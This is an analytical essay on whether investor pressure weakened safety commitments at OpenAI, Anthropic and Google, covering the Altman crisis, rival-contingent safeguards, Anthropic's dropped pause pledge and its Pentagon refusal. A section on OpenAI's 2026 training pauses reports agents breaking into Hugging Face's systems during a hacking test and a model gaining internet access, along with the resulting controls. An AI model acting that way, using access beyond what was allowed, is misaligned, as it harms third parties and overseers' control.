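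| Date | Company | Event | Nearest funding event |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI | Board dismisses Sam Altman, then takes him back | Employee share sale at $86 billion, still pending |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Alignment team closes without its promised computing | $6.6 billion round, five months later |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Allows weaker safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them | Amazon's second $4 billion, five weeks later |
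| February 2025 | Google | Makes some safeguards depend on rivals; drops its pledge on weapons | None |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a risky model | SoftBank contract, two weeks earlier |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its commitment to pause alone | $30 billion round, 12 days earlier |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Refuses the Pentagon's terms | $30 billion round, two weeks earlier |
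| August to October 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses some training twice and tightens its rules | Unfinished round at over $1 trillion |

Anthropic has raised money so often that a policy change close to a funding event is weak evidence of a connection, even where the dates look suspicious. From January 2025 to November 2026, it completed a round or a large share sale in six of the 23 months. Fourteen of the 23 were either one of those months or next to one, so a policy change in a randomly chosen month would have had about a 60% chance of looking connected to a funding event.

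A record of an investor asking for something is much better evidence. Without one, competition, government pressure and new evidence about risk are plausible other explanations, and there may have been several causes.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Five days later he was returning as chief executive, and three of the four were leaving the board.

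Investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, by far the largest, learned of it just before the public did. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft could afford to hire OpenAI's staff. On November 20, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new research team there. Most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone.

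Other investors also wanted Altman back. Khosla Ventures said so publicly, and press reports described investors who were considering a lawsuit against the board.

The employees had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Shares that would have brought an employee $1 million in the sale were worth about $340,000 at OpenAI's valuation that January, and might have been worth very little if most of the staff had left. According to reports at the time, the sale was in doubt without Altman. It went ahead after he returned.

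The letter gave other reasons, saying that the directors had offered no evidence for their accusation and had told managers that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The directors' remark was a defensible statement of the nonprofit's legal duties, but it was unlikely to win over the company's employees.

The crisis isn't a clear case of a weakened safety commitment. The board accused Altman of a lack of candor, not of breaking a rule about testing or release. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, partly disagrees. She said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

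It is a much clearer case of investor influence, because several investors asked for a specific outcome and got it. The staff might have succeeded without the investors, but Microsoft's offer made their threat to resign far more credible. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a salary and perhaps valuable shares, but the offer would have replaced the salary and kept the team together. The directors who stayed and the new ones who joined them had also seen what could happen to a board that used its powers against the chief executive.

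### Computing for the alignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the work.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported later that month that the team never got close to its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

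The promise covered only a share of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's total later tripled, the team's full allotment would have been less than 7% of it. OpenAI apparently failed to keep the commitment even though it required a smaller share of the company's resources each time the company raised money.

Competition best explains why OpenAI did not provide the computers it had promised for safety research, since the same chips could train and run the products it was selling against Google's. Investors may have contributed indirectly, because Microsoft earned more when those products sold well, but there is no sign that an investor asked OpenAI to withhold the computers. The promise was also unusually easy to break, since nobody outside the company could see how it divided its computers. No government was involved, and no new evidence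 had made the research seem less necessary.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each reserved the right to loosen safeguards if competitors did not have them. Suppose a rival releases an unfiltered model that helps amateurs make a dangerous pathogen. A careful company with a similar model can keep its filters, but anyone who wants the information will go to the rival. The company then loses some legitimate customers because of its filters, which prevent little harm. But if every company loosens its safeguards for this reason, they will all end up matching the least careful one.

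Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that under the new version Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then also argue for regulation to the US government.

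Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 with a revised framework that described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Meta's first framework, published that month, contained a similar idea. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable certain catastrophes, so the promise might not cover a model that only matched what a competitor had already released.

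In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

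SoftBank had signed its $40 billion contract two weeks before this update, but its published condition concerned how OpenAI divided profits. Google had made much the same change two months earlier, when it had no funding round to complete. The order in which the clauses appeared suggests that the companies were watching one another, and competition is enough to explain all of the clauses without investor influence.

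### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to have specific safeguards in place if a model became capable enough to cause a certain kind of catastrophe, and to stop training or releasing such models if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer includes the promise to stop.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It still promises at least the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it activated in May 2025. The weakening concerns more capable models:

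- Security strong enough to stop other governments from stealing a model used to be a commitment for the next level. It is now a recommendation to the whole industry.
- Anthropic had promised a written case that risks were acceptable once a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The trigger is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the written case is only recommended.
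- Radiological and nuclear risks have disappeared from the policy without an explanation.

Raising the trigger for a safeguard and turning a promise into a recommendation both weaken a commitment. How much Anthropic gave up is less clear, because an exception for careless rivals had made its old promise conditional since 2024. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, and now starts with weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

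An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two situations in which the company would still delay a model at the new, higher threshold. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level has catastrophic risk under control, and Anthropic would wait until it could match them. One careless competitor near the frontier would rule out both situations. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might soon reach the threshold, and with OpenAI close behind, neither promise seems likely to require a pause.

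The company added requirements that it publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of explicitly nonbinding safety goals. If it justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its models with other companies' models, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a say in some decisions that their charter powers don't cover. But the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy, so it could take this power away.

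### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the later safeguards were probably impossible for one company alone. On the last point it cited the research organization RAND, which describes the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible".

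The first reason is that the evidence of danger is ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the danger is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the danger is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. This is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weak reason to stop promising to pause, because uncertainty can equally justify more caution. Until then, Anthropic had responded to uncertainty by adding safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

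Competition better explains the pause. According to the policy, if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the Wall Street Journal's account, which blamed competitive pressure, left a lot out but wasn't wrong.

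Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset. He argued that the old policy had always allowed for revision but could easily give readers the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". Many outsiders read it that way, and according to Mowshowitz, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Anthropic had done little to correct the impression while it helped the company's reputation.

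The old promise could also have done harm if Anthropic kept it only formally. Crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason to decide that its models hadn't crossed one. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an open admission to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that the change makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, because a report of high risk may not cause the scandal that breaking a promise to pause would have.

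Anthropic announced its $30 billion Series G on February 12, twelve days before the new policy took effect. No public document shows an investor asking for the change. Investors were offering the company far more money than it had raised in any earlier round, so few had much leverage. They may have known that the rewrite was coming and invested partly for that reason, which would be investor selection. Founders and employees with shares in a $380 billion company had more to lose from a pause than they had in 2023, and they could see that without investors pointing it out.

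Government pressure is the hardest of the four to weigh. On February 24 itself, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. This ultimatum probably had little to do with the new rules on pausing, since the dispute was about what the military could do with the models and the Pentagon gained nothing from those rules. Anthropic says the wider political climate did matter, because its original plan relied on governments eventually requiring the same safeguards of everyone.

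### What Google and Meta did over the same period

Google and Meta also backed away from earlier commitments. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or add further checks, if a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which independent reviewers graded AI companies on evidence up to June 3, advised Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

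Two companies that didn't need investors' money loosened the same kind of promise as two that did, which is the best evidence against blaming investors for the pattern as a whole. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently given the same explanation, that no single company could slow down without regulation.

A company's source of money is evidently also a poor predictor of its grade, though the grades cover much more than pause commitments. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, which had raised tens of billions of dollars from outsiders, fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

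The comparison has a serious weakness because Google and Meta compete with companies that investors finance. If OpenAI and Anthropic had raised much less, Google might have felt less pressure to hurry, so their investors could have weakened Google's promises without having any say in how Google is run. Comparing the four companies can show that promises can weaken without a direct demand from an investor, but not what would have happened if nobody had financed Google and Meta's competitors.

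Laws, by contrast, seem to have made companies' safety frameworks longer without restoring the promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute says five companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but it found that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. Meta's new framework gave more detail about how dangerous uses might arise, but the institute still wanted measurable thresholds. It also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

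In February 2025, Google also dropped a pledge, in its published principles since 2018, that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. As its investors watched, Anthropic soon had to decide whether to make a similar concession.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

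The Defense Department wanted its AI contractors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contracts excluded two uses: mass surveillance inside the United States and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. On February 26, chief executive Dario Amodei published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), in which he refused to remove the exclusions. By then, officials had threatened to drop Claude, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply.

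Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that two other investors, the venture firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ, had contacted Anthropic's executives. Seven people told Reuters that investors had repeated their support for the company while pressing it to find a solution. Some complained that Amodei had antagonized officials he should have cultivated, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

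Investors wanted to stop a ban on the use of Anthropic's products by any company that works for the Pentagon, and none is reported to have asked Anthropic to drop either exclusion. But any settlement would presumably have required some concession, so this is the clearest known case of investors pressing Anthropic in a dispute over a safety limit.

Amazon had the most complicated interests. It was an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, and had provided Claude to the government for classified work. It was also a government contractor, so a broad ban could have forced it to choose between two important customers, Anthropic and the government. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Some investors stayed silent for reasons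 other than disapproval. One feared making things worse, and another said Anthropic had asked its backers to say nothing.

Smaller investors disagreed with one another. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six people who had invested in the company:

- Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he did not agree with Anthropic's position.
- J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought the company should be realistic about adversaries with fewer scruples.
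- Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company and said the refusal was right even if it didn't.
- Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital had publicly praised Amodei as a champion of ethics.

Mathews adds that, besides its early backers from effective altruism, Anthropic had a strong base of European investors, who were probably less sympathetic to the Pentagon. Investor selection may therefore have made the refusal easier. But the opinions of Amazon and a few others counted for much more than those of Anthropic's some 270 smaller investors.

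The pressure did not work. Hegseth's department confirmed the supply chain designation in a letter on March 4, and Amodei (2026) announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic would sue. Some investors had told Reuters that he could not give in without alienating employees and the customers who admired his stance. Claude had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. The employees and customers who might leave if Amodei gave in were therefore at least as important to him as the investors who wanted a settlement.

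### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. The wider damage was harder to estimate. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic was saying the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic had reason to give a high figure because it was challenging the designation in court, but even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the contract.

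Courts have split over the designations, which Hegseth made under two different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, agreeing that the restrictions could endanger military operations. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

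Three months after the refusal, investors in the Series H valued Anthropic at two and a half times its February valuation. Its sales of coding tools probably mattered far more to them than the dispute, so the round doesn't prove that they approved of the refusal. But it suggests that the fears some of them had expressed in March about customers and future share sales were exaggerated.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week Anthropic refused. OpenAI officials said the company had the same two red lines as Anthropic and that the government had accepted them. If so, the two companies differed less over principle than over how much they trusted the government's wording and existing law. Defense officials had argued that Anthropic's exclusions were unnecessary because the law already prohibited both uses. Amodei disagreed, pointing out that the government could legally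 buy detailed records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them on a huge scale.

Amodei's position on weapons was narrower than many of his admirers assumed. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but objected that today's AI was not reliable enough to control them. If reliability improved, Anthropic could drop its exclusion of such weapons in response to that evidence and still be consistent.

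Anthropic had also given up revenue for a policy before the dispute. Amodei wrote that it had forgone several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision pleased the US government and the refusal angered it, so a wish to please officials can't explain both. Investors gained nothing directly from either. Together, the two decisions make it hard to argue that Anthropic abandons any policy that becomes expensive, but both concern who may use its models and for what. The commitment it weakened that February concerned whether to build more powerful models, where the possible cost was far higher.

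### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI tightened some of its safety practices while it was short of money. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited access to the internet.

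OpenAI then introduced new rules. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also pass a review before moving a model from research to internal use, and another before releasing it.

During the second pause, OpenAI was asking investors for $30 billion. An investor who cared only about speed would have disliked the delay, and OpenAI needed that investor's money more than Anthropic had in February. Under the theory, OpenAI's commitments should have weakened then, but they became stricter. One possible reason is that investors also fear accidents. A company whose agents attack another business can expect lawsuits, and California sued OpenAI in November.

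New evidence about risk is the most natural explanation for both pauses, since each followed an incident that OpenAI could not dismiss as hypothetical. Government pressure probably helped, because California's attorney general could already enforce the terms of the restructuring. The pauses also cost OpenAI little, since they lasted less than four weeks in total and it could keep selling its existing models. They show that the company will stop briefly after something goes wrong, but a promise to stop beforehand would demand more.

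### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day Anthropic set the price of its shares, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that the company was "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company used its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that would benefit it.

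The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the statement as a challenge to the company ahead of its listing. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the economist Oliver Hart. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that Guillaume Verdon, who is better known for wanting AI to develop faster, also signed. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should have done instead. Some signatories work for Anthropic's competitors or helped to found them.

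The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate. The claim that it did so quietly is harder to defend, because the company announced the February change in a long post and Karnofsky published another. However, Anthropic lists no marked-up comparison for version 3.0, the largest change, though it provides them for three later revisions between April and May. Readers who wanted to see exactly which promises had been removed had to compare the old and new versions themselves or rely on outside analysts.

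The claim about investors is more doubtful. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably helped it win over its first backers. Mathews describes one Series D investor who remembered how frightened Amodei had looked while discussing the dangers of AI. But Mowshowitz read the prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, so public investors had little reason to think the company would stop.

The statement had no visible effect on the share price. Critics had left messages protesting the listing outside the company's headquarters, as pictured in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it.

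Anthropic had already answered a similar accusation in September, when a departing researcher said it was "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports a spokesperson's reply that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it would slow development. The spokesperson's claim has some support, since Anthropic received the highest grade in the summer's safety index. The policy is a weaker defense because, under the version in force since February, the company promises to delay its most capable models only when it is clearly ahead of its rivals or when all its rivals are being careful too.
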